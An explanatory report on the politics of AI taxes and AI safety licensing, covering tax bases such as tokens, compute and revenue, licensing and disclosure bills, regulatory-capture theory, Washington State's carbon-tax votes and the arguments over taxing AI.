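# The politics of AI taxes and AI safety licensing: arguments, coalitions, legislation and polls

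## What is an AI tax, and what is an AI safety license?

An AI tax is a levy on companies that build or run artificial intelligence. It can be charged on chips, electricity, the text their models process, their revenue or their shares. An AI safety license is a permit that a developer must get from a public authority before it may train or release a powerful model. A developer subject only to a tax can go ahead without that approval.

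Neither idea is new. OpenAI advocated licenses for the most powerful models in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI taxes grew out of an older, mostly theoretical argument about taxing robots. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts how, within a few years, that argument turned into bills in Congress, action in state legislatures and proposals from the heads of AI companies.

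### What an AI tax falls on

Any tax proposal must specify what the law measures and taxes (the tax base), who owes the money (the taxpayer) and who sends it to the government (the remitter). Faivre and Cen distinguish these because they often differ. With a sales tax, for example, the shopper owes the tax and the store remits it. Incidence refers to who ends up bearing the cost once prices adjust. An AI company that owes a tax may pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices.

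*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the possible taxes into those on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation. A final group covers general reforms, such as a wealth tax, that would apply to AI fortunes along with all others.

The token is the tax base that has drawn the most specialized proposals. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes a token as a piece of data, such as a word, that a language model uses to process information and produce a response. Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, thinks the token is a workable unit because AI companies already count usage to bill their largest customers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge, applied at the point of sale, on inference, which is the running of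 a trained model to answer requests. The tax can be a fixed sum per token or a percentage of the sale price, and either the buyer or the seller can owe it. In the version that Faivre and Cen discuss, the user owes the tax and the model provider may collect it. They add that such a tax mostly misses the training of new models, since a developer does not sell tokens to itself.

A revenue tax charges the AI company on its sales. Governments usually tax corporate profit, but Ramzanali's reason for targeting revenue is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Casar's own bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), combines a token tax with a revenue tax. Large AI companies would owe tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to the announcement from the Office of Rep.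 Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so there may be no sale to tax. For these models, the bill would tax the company that deploys the model, if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

Taxes on chips apply earlier in the AI supply chain. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment, paid by data center operators, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, paid by importers or exporters. A compute tax is similar but applies to processing power instead of hardware. Faivre and Cen point out that a compute tax on purchases of data center computing covers training as well as inference.

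An AI tax can also apply to the electricity used by data centers, where developers train and run their models. The data center's operator pays it. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity, and projected that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At that rate, a data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data center electricity. Such a tax can easily cover computing unrelated to AI unless the law separates the two.

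Legislatures can also raise the industry's tax bill without creating a new tax, by ending a tax break. Bonus depreciation, for instance, lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of spreading it over years. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to end it for data centers. The following month, Senator Ron Wyden circulated a plan that would do the same and add a tax on data center operators' gross receipts. Data center owners and investors would pay the higher taxes.

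The most unusual tax base is stock. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax that companies pay in shares instead of cash (Thomson Reuters, *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*). It would apply to AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year (Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

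### What an AI tax is for

Some supporters want an AI tax for the revenue. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, so if AI moves income from wages to profits and capital gains, the government collects less even while the economy grows. A tax on AI could fill part of that gap, largely regardless of how Congress spends the money.

Compensating workers is a narrower aim, and it usually requires an earmark, a promise in law that the revenue will go to a named purpose. Faivre and Cen observe that without one, lawmakers can spend the proceeds on anything. Casar's bill would earmark the revenue for a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would also raise the tax rate automatically if unemployment rises.

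A tax can also be used to slow AI development. Economists call a tax corrective, or Pigouvian after the economist Arthur Pigou, when it is meant to reduce a harmful activity by making it more expensive. A carbon tax is a familiar example. According to *Taxing AI compute would be a mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes AI taxes, some of the largest proponents of an AI tax say it would slow development. But ITIF says they want this so that policymakers and workers have time to adjust, which is still mainly an economic concern.

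These aims conflict. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax which sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. The effects of a tax therefore depend on its base. A compute tax on training discourages companies from developing better models, while a token tax discourages both productive and wasteful use of models. A tax on true windfall profits would discourage neither development nor use, because the investment would still be worth making after the tax.

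Faivre and Cen also suggest using the money to fund regulators, a use more closely related to safety than the others. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. An AI tax could give the office steadier funding, though the tax itself would not set any safety rules.

### Which models safety rules cover

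Safety rules usually apply to frontier models, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That definition changes as the technology advances. Legislators need a fixed standard, and they have mostly settled on a compute threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

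California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and fully applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Among the models that the research group Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026, CSIS counted three above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two.

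### The ladder from disclosure to prohibition

Safety rules differ in how much power they give the state to stop AI developers. The weakest are disclosure laws, which require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents but don't let the state block a model's release. The leading example is SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires AI developers to make their safety and security protocols public (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

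Mandatory standards go further by setting out what a developer must do to make a model safe, without requiring permission for each model. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. American law requires less. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, makes AI companies submit their safety practices to an independent audit. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, maintains that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks.

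If the government has a power to block, developers can still release a model without permission, but the government can act against one it judges unsafe. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The power would apply in certain emergencies, including a loss of control over the model. A company that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

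Under a prior license, a developer may not proceed until the regulator approves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and lists three points when a government could require it: before training, before the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or before customers get access through an API, an online connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The timing matters a lot to a company, because a refusal before training comes before it has spent most of the money. The campaign group ControlAI wants a three-tier system that starts with a license to train models with more than 10^25 operations. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, instead calls for a mandatory check before public release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens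 preapproval of training runs to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

The strictest option is an outright ban, under which developers cannot get permission through any amount of testing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a bill that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also impose something close to licensing on other advanced AI, pausing development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

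Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws, so a federal bill can add national duties while removing state ones. The draft Great American AI Act has a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A legislator might vote against such a bill because they think its federal rules are too strict, or because it would override stricter state rules.

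### Why the two are hard to compare

Most American proposals to tax AI are about jobs and revenue. Gordon and Patel find that many people who want to tax AI simply want to raise money for workers it displaces. The bills of summer 2026 have similar aims. Casar's would pay for jobs programs, Sanders's could pay for direct distributions to Americans, and Salinas suggested spending the revenue from her electricity tax on public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup. These goals don't depend on whether a particular model is dangerous, so people can support or oppose a token tax regardless of their views, if any, on frontier safety.

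The word "licensing" causes the opposite problem, because people apply it, or words like it, to rules that are weaker than a license. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would report what it found, but the bill would not let it refuse a release because a model did badly. Even so, the headline of Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) presented the bill as a system of approval, and the article reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria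 before deployment. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which welcomes the bill, describes it as a duty to disclose information before deployment. The bill does mention licensing as one of the things the department should consider when it recommends a permanent system to Congress.

A bill can also become stricter or weaker while keeping its name. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The version the governor signed is much closer to California's disclosure law. A poll or endorsement from the summer of 2025 therefore refers to a stricter bill than the law now in force.

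The federal government's conduct is the hardest case to classify. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any mandatory license for new AI models. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. LawAI, a legal research group, and the Center for American Progress both call the result de facto licensing. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed. For the companies, this looks much like needing a license before release. Yet no act of Congress requires the approval, and the export controls used against Anthropic were a power to block access.

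## Why might a legislature prefer a rule to a tax?

A government that wants less of some activity can charge for it or restrict it. Economists have mostly recommended charging, but in environmental policy American legislatures have mostly chosen restrictions. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) tries to explain why. In theory, a pollution tax achieves a given cut in emissions at the lowest total cost, because the firms that can cut cheaply do most of the cutting. Yet Congress usually wrote standards, and made them much stricter for new plants than for old ones. The few times it created a market in pollution permits, it nearly always gave the permits to existing polluters for free. Congress made these choices partly because of what firms want from government and partly because of which costs voters notice.

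### What an industry can get from a rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

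Stigler wanted to explain why the oil industry sought import quotas rather than cash. The federal quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and by his figures the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He argued that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the business, whereas they could keep the quotas to themselves. A tariff, which is a tax on imports, would also have limited foreign oil, but the Treasury would have collected the profit.

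Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Occupational licenses restrict entry even more directly, because practicing without one is a crime.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He expected large and urban occupations to win state licensing laws earlier than others, but more than half of his estimates for eleven occupations were not statistically significant. He also found that politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. Under the oil program, the smallest refiners received import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's core weaknesses.

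Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, later gave a milder version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In this version, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can absorb the cost more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman's version doesn't assume a conspiracy and is easier to apply to AI.

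### A tax and a quota in numbers

In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of politics, compared taxes and direct controls from the polluting firm's point of view. A limit on output can make an industry richer, but a tax that cuts output to the same level cannot.

Suppose demand for a product is P = 20 − Q/10, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs $10 to make, including a normal return for the owners. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so firms sell 100 units at $10 and make no extra profit. The government wants to cut output to 80. Buyers will take exactly 80 units when the price is $12, so any policy that reaches the target has to raise the price by $2. Buyers then pay a total of $160 above cost for the 80 units, and the policies differ in who gets that money.

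| Policy | Price | Units sold | Government receives | Firms' extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax of $2 per unit | $12 | 80 | $160 | $0 |
| Free quotas for 80 units | $12 | 80 | $0 | $160 |
| Auctioned quotas for 80 units | $12 | 80 | $160 | $0 |

With an auction, firms bid up to $2 for the right to sell a unit, which is what it is worth to them, and the money goes to the state. Customers lose the same amount under all three policies: $160 in higher prices on the units they still buy and $20 of value on the units they give up. They therefore have no direct reason to prefer one policy, unless the government returns the revenue to them. Firms are $160 better off with free quotas than with a tax or an auction, and would even choose free quotas over no regulation.

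The example understates the losses a tax can cause, because it assumes that every unit costs the same to make, so firms can shrink without losing money. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a firm's unit cost depends on how much it produces, and Keohane and colleagues explain that a tax then causes losses until enough firms have left the industry. The profit from a quota attracts new firms, so it lasts only if something keeps them out. That helps explain why established companies might welcome standards that are stricter for new plants.

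The evidence that real firms fit this theory is mixed. Keohane and colleagues discuss two studies. Maloney and McCormick found that federal limits on cotton dust raised the value of cotton producers, as the theory implies, but a more comprehensive study by Hughes, Magat and Ricks reached the opposite conclusion. In 1997 there were almost no direct tests of what firms lobby for, and the few cases also conflicted. DuPont supported a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in large part because it was among the firms best able to develop substitutes. But legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water pollution rules even when that producer stood to gain on its competitors.

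A legislature may also have a good reason to prefer a quantity limit that is unrelated to anyone's profits. *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe's comment on Buchanan and Tullock's article, noted that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely well founded when regulators are uncertain about costs and damage. A tax fixes the price of pollution but leaves the amount uncertain. If the damage rises steeply past some point, a government may reasonably want to fix the amount instead. Someone who fears that a single AI model could cause a catastrophe might want licensing for this reason alone.

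### Who organizes, and what voters notice

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted the politics of regulation by who bears the costs and who benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of a book Wilson edited, describes his four types. If costs and benefits are both spread across the public, the result is majoritarian politics. If both fall on narrow groups, it is interest group politics. Client politics arises when a narrow group benefits and everyone bears a small part of the cost. In an example from Keohane and colleagues, peanut quotas and price supports in the 1980s cost each consumer $1.23 a year, too little to lobby over, and gained each peanut farmer $11,100. In entrepreneurial politics, a few firms bear the costs of something that benefits the public at large, so somebody has to rouse people who each have little at stake.

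An AI tax that feeds the general budget belongs under entrepreneurial politics. Earmarking the revenue, for example for a jobs program, moves the tax toward interest group politics, because the people who would run or use the program have a reason to fight for it. Safety licensing is harder to place. It is entrepreneurial if it mainly burdens developers, but it is client politics if it shields the largest of them from competition. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection, which applies here, that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Wilson himself thought capture theory was much too simple and put a lot of weight on ideas, including those an agency's executives had learned in college a decade or two before.

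Ideas and interests can also work together. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled his surprise, while reviewing federal regulations, that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared losing them. He compared them to bootleggers, who benefit when Sunday closing laws shut the legal bars. Baptists lobby vigorously for the same laws on moral grounds, so legislators can serve the bootleggers while most citizens see only a concern for the public interest. A tax can also have self-interested supporters, such as firms that sell an untaxed substitute or groups that expect to receive the revenue, but the taxed firms will rarely be among them.

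Keohane and colleagues add several reasons why legislators and campaigners prefer rules, whatever the industry wants. The cost of a standard is harder to see than the cost of a tax because it is hidden in the price of goods. A standard can also sound strict in the text of a law but come with quiet exemptions or weak enforcement, which lets politicians take credit without a fight. Standards give Congress more control over who pays, too. Environmental groups disliked pollution taxes partly because they seemed to sell a right to pollute. The groups also had tactical objections, since tax rates are hard to raise later and tax bills go to the tax-writing committees, which are usually more conservative than the environmental ones. According to DeLong, the Environmental Protection Agency would not seriously consider charges on water pollution because it, too, feared being accused of selling licenses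 to pollute.

Legislatures can still choose taxes. Keohane and colleagues expected the revenue to become more attractive as pressure to reduce the deficit grew. Their theory of why governments avoid taxes also has trouble explaining Europe, where, as they conceded, environmental taxes were far more common than tradeable permits, although mostly too low to reduce pollution.

### How far this fits AI

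The part of Buchanan and Tullock's model that covers taxes applies fairly easily to AI. A token tax raises the price of using an AI model, the government keeps the revenue, and the developer sells less. If the developer cannot pass on the whole tax, it also earns less on each token it still sells.

A safety license is a poor match for the quota in this comparison, because a developer licensed to release a model can sell as many tokens as customers will buy. The license doesn't cap output, so it doesn't push up the price, and the $160 never appears. A license would resemble a quota only if it rationed something, such as the number of approved models or the computing power available for training.

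It could still help large companies by raising the cost of entry. If the government in the example instead left output alone but required each firm to pass a safety review costing $40, a firm that sells 80 units could recover the cost by adding 50 cents to each, while a firm that sells 10 would have to add $4. If newcomers start small, the review protects the large firm almost as a quota would, which is a simple version of Peltzman's argument about drugs and banks. The strength of the effect depends on the law's threshold. Exempting small developers removes most of it, but a growing company must still pass the review once it reaches the threshold. Whether AI licensing would protect incumbents in practice is contested.

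A license also has drawbacks that a quota in the model doesn't have, including delay. Stigler cited a finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay. A developer whose AI model waits three months for approval loses three months of sales, while a rival whose model is already approved can keep selling.

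The other is that a license can be refused. A firm with a free quota knows what it has, but a license applicant may spend heavily on a model and then be barred from releasing it. Officials would have reason to be cautious. In DeLong's account of Wilson's book, drug regulators dread approving a harmful drug more than they dread the deaths caused by delaying a good one. An AI licensing office that approved a dangerous model would face the same kind of blame. A company's support for licensing may therefore reasonably depend on whether it is sure to get a license.

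Keohane and colleagues compare different ways to reach the same environmental goal, but most AI taxes and safety licenses have different goals. A legislature that passes a safety rule and rejects an AI tax may therefore do so because it cares more about safety than revenue, regardless of what the companies wanted.

### Carbon policy in Washington State

Climate policy is a better test of the theory, because governments have proposed both taxes and quantity limits for the same problem. Washington State's voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, and its legislature passed a cap on emissions in 2021.

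The two ballot measures differed mainly in how they would have used the revenue. Both would have started by charging $15 per ton of carbon dioxide. Initiative 732, in 2016, was meant to be revenue-neutral. It would have cut the state sales tax from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, cut a business tax for manufacturers, and paid a rebate to low-income working families. It won 40.75 percent of the vote. Initiative 1631, in 2018, would have spent nearly all the revenue on clean air, energy, water and forest projects, and won 43.44 percent. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the results precinct by precinct. They found that earmarking the revenue for green projects raised support by 3.3 percentage points in liberal precincts and lowered it by 0.7 in conservative ones. The earmark therefore helped, but by much less than the measure needed to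 pass.

Opponents' spending cannot fully explain the defeats. Opponents outspent supporters by $31.6 million to $16.4 million in 2018, but in 2016 supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one and lost by a wider margin. According to EPIC's *Soren Anderson, Michigan State University* (2017), the state Democratic party and leading environmental groups opposed the 2016 measure because they worried that it would lose revenue and because spending plans polled better.

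Anderson and colleagues estimate that the tax would have cost the average person $266 a year, and that voters on average put little value on what they would get in return, including the 2016 tax cuts. This fits the argument about visible costs. But ideology, which Buchanan and Tullock's model does not account for, explained about 90 percent of the variation between precincts. The researchers inferred ideology from votes on matters such as gun laws and the minimum wage. They also qualified their claim about cost. In 2019 they wrote that resistance to higher energy prices explained opposition in the average precinct, but in the version published in 2023 they wrote that expected energy costs "partly" explained it.

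Opinion surveys had suggested a much better result. In 2016, half of Americans supported taxing carbon-based fuels. In 2018, 68 percent supported requiring fossil fuel companies to pay a carbon tax, though that question named someone else as the payer. Surveys also find that Americans would rather spend the revenue on green projects than return it through rebates or tax cuts. Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people around the country during the 2018 campaign. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, they found that support for Initiative 1631 was 20 points lower in Washington than elsewhere, while support for eleven other environmental policies showed no such gap. They attributed the difference to the campaigns. They also forecast that the 2018 measure would have failed in every state except Vermont, where it would have passed with 50.2 percent.

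The survey cannot show that voters who turn against a tax would have accepted a standard. Washington's voters had just been through two campaigns over carbon taxes, but they had not seen a similar $31 million campaign about what the other eleven policies would cost them.

The most detailed evidence of what a regulated firm wanted comes from the oil company BP. It had called for a price on carbon since at least 2015, yet spent $13 million to defeat the 2018 fee, according to The Intercept (2018). Less than two years later, it was running advertisements for a state bill to cap emissions and sell pollution allowances, according to The Chronicle's *New BP ad campaign calls on Washington Legislature to put a price*. That bill was a forerunner of the Climate Commitment Act of 2021, which BP helped draft, according to The New Republic. Opponents tried to repeal the act by ballot in 2024, but voters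 kept it. BP had supported keeping the act, while the regional oil association was officially neutral, according to Axios' *Washington state's upcoming climate test* (2024).

Buchanan and Tullock's model explains BP's support for the cap only so far as the law gave allowances away. BP resembles the firm in the model in that it fought the tax and helped write the cap. But firms in the model profit only from quotas they get for free, and the Climate Commitment Act makes industrial polluters buy credits from the state, as InvestigateWest's *Behold Washington's 'new beginning' in its fight against climate change* describes. BP's *Politico Interview* (2021), a set of internal talking points for an interview, gives a different reason for the company's opposition to the 2018 fee, which is that the fee did not cover the whole economy and exempted some of the state's largest emitters. That explanation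 is self-serving but not implausible, since a refiner is worse off if it pays a fee that its neighbors escape.

### What the theory predicts for AI

Companies that sell AI will probably oppose taxes of any size on tokens, computing power or revenue, because they receive none of the money. Their business customers are likely to oppose them too. Stigler noticed that licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which he thought had both the motive and the means to resist paying more. The businesses that use AI most are in a similar position. Opposition will probably soften if a tax replaces something businesses like less. The Tax Policy Center's *Why Carbon Taxes Are So Hard To Pass* suggests that businesses would be more likely to support a federal carbon tax because it would replace clean air regulations. The AI equivalent might be a modest tax in exchange for federal preemption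 of state laws.

Large developers that already have safety staff and models on the market are the most likely to accept a license, especially if the law exempts existing models or sets tests they know they can pass. Small developers just above the threshold will probably object the most, along with any that plan to grow past it. Those far below it have little reason to care. Even large developers are likely to become less willing as the regulator gets more freedom to refuse a license, and to prefer disclosure laws or mandatory standards to licensing.

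Legislatures will probably pass safety rules more easily than taxes, and those rules will often combine strict language with generous exemptions. The taxes that pass are likely to be hard for voters to notice, such as the end of a tax break. Polls will probably show support for taxing AI companies until someone funds a campaign against a particular bill.

These arguments would look weaker if large AI companies spent money to pass a tax that gave them nothing in return. A public endorsement would be weaker evidence, since BP endorsed carbon pricing in general for years while fighting a particular carbon price. The same caution applies to a company that praises licensing. The arguments would also look weaker if small developers backed a strict license that didn't exempt them, while the largest companies fought it even though it spared their own existing models, or if a legislature passed a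 broad, visible AI tax before any binding safety rule.

A large company's support for licensing would be weak evidence that it is sincerely worried about its own technology, because a company that wants protection from newcomers could support licensing too. Yandle described the same pattern with bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. A better test is whether the company still supports the bill after lawmakers amend it to cover models already on sale. A company that wanted safety should still support it, while one that wanted protection from newcomers would no longer have that reason to.

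## What are the arguments over taxing AI?

American politicians who want to tax AI mostly argue that it will make a few people very rich and put many others out of work. Their opponents reply that mass layoffs have not happened and that a tax would slow the economy. Neither side talks much about safety, although a few researchers and bloggers have proposed taxes to slow the development of dangerous models.

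### Sharing the gains

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the argument about inequality in *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), an article for Time. She cited technology executives' warnings that AI could create a "permanent underclass." She proposed a new tax on the energy that data centers use, plus a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax that would reach well beyond the AI industry. According to excerpts in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, she would spend the revenue on universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance.

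Warren also thinks the public has already paid for part of the technology. In a video titled *It's time to tax AI and invest in people*, her office argued that AI companies relied on human creativity and taxpayer-funded research. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) worries that a powerful few could profit from knowledge that people accumulated over centuries. On this view, the public deserves a share of the profits even if nobody loses a job.

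That is a better argument for taxing wealth in general than for a special tax on AI, since most of the gains go to people who own shares. ITEP wants to reform the taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to Leddy, and Gordon and Patel also recommend taxing capital more broadly. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very wealthy but rejects a tax on tokens and robots. *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu's commentary for the center-right Tax Foundation, adds that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits. Casar answers that employers may fire workers before AI companies show any profit, and that a token tax would collect money in the meantime.

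### Layoffs and the cost of hiring

Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wants a tax both to delay layoffs and to pay for new jobs. He warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and proposes a program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the New Deal. He would also fund retraining, but he compares retraining alone to giving the Titanic's passengers swimming lessons. Congress would adjust the tax rate so that the program creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. His precedent is a fee on telephone companies that subsidizes service for low-income households and changes every quarter to meet its revenue goal.

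A low tax could not pay for a program that large. Employing one million people at $50,000 a year would cost $50 billion in wages alone, and a 3 percent tax would need about $1.7 trillion in taxable AI revenue to cover it. Casar's bill would raise the rate as unemployment rises, but a much higher rate would discourage the sales it taxes. Gordon and Patel expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope.

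Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a narrower argument in an August 2026 essay. Employers owe payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot right away. The tax system therefore "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*. He expects a tax on tokens and robots to slow the shift away from human labor only "a little," but also to raise money for retraining and the safety net as people work less and pay less income tax. Still, in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he called it a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime.

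Muresianu denies that the tax code favors automation. He points out that firms can deduct everything they pay their workers, but have historically had to spread the deduction for equipment over several years, which makes it worth less. Congress recently let firms deduct the full cost of short-lived equipment immediately, as they do wages, but most long-lived assets still get worse treatment.

His point about deductions doesn't address Gates's point about payroll taxes. Suppose a company can spend $50,000 on either a worker's wages or an AI service that does the same job. It can deduct either expense from its taxable income, but a 10 percent payroll tax would add $5,000 to the cost of the worker and nothing to the cost of the AI. The real gap may be smaller, because employers can recover some of the payroll tax by offering lower wages. The gap may also reverse if the company instead buys an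 asset that it has to deduct over decades. It is therefore too broad to say that the tax code favors either workers or machines, but Gates's argument seems stronger for AI that a company buys as a subscription.

### Support from business

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has offered to pay an AI tax. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he suggests a surcharge of, for example, 10 percent on token charges, which would roughly match the 10 percent that he says employers pay in payroll taxes. Congress would put the money in a fund reserved for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it. He argues that nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest, so a law that set the benefits now might choose the wrong ones.

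DuckDuckGo offers AI features but would pay this tax as a customer of the leading AI companies, and one would expect business customers to resist it. Still, Weinberg speaks for one company, and he offered to support a tax that his competitors would also pay.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the extreme inequality he expects from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds." He also told the world's billionaires that it was in their interest to support a good version of such a policy, because otherwise they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob" (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). He has suggested a 3 percent tax on the revenue from using AI models, which he called reasonable though against his economic interest (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*,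 2026).

In his practical argument, he assumes that some tax is coming anyway. If so, a company gains by helping to design it, whether or not the executive's moral concern is genuine. Faivre and Cen warn that well-funded AI companies could use their influence to get a narrow tax base and generous exemptions, shifting the cost to smaller firms and users. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes then before Congress.

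### Whether the job losses are real

Muresianu's main objection is that the predicted disruption has not appeared. When he wrote, unemployment was 4.4 percent and 83.7 percent of Americans of prime working age were in the labor force, a stronger job market than in most of the 2010s. Hiring for entry-level office jobs had slowed, but he saw only weak evidence that AI was the main cause. Some in the industry have also become less alarmed. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

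ITIF goes further and calls mass unemployment extraordinarily unlikely. It estimates that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation, and expects many of the people affected to find other work as lower prices increase demand. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, similarly says that a robot tax would "solve a problem that does not exist," according to Manufacturing Dive.

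Casar concedes that the pessimists may be wrong, but he would rather prepare for a crisis needlessly than face one unprepared. Andrew Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call in June 2026 that the tax proposals make sense if AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web. He added that AI has that potential, but nobody knows whether it will be that disruptive.

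Employment figures from a technology's early years can't show whether it will cause mass layoffs later, but they do weaken the case for a large tax now. A tax that starts low and rises with unemployment, as in Casar's bill, partly answers this objection, because workers and companies would bear the full cost only if the layoffs came. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

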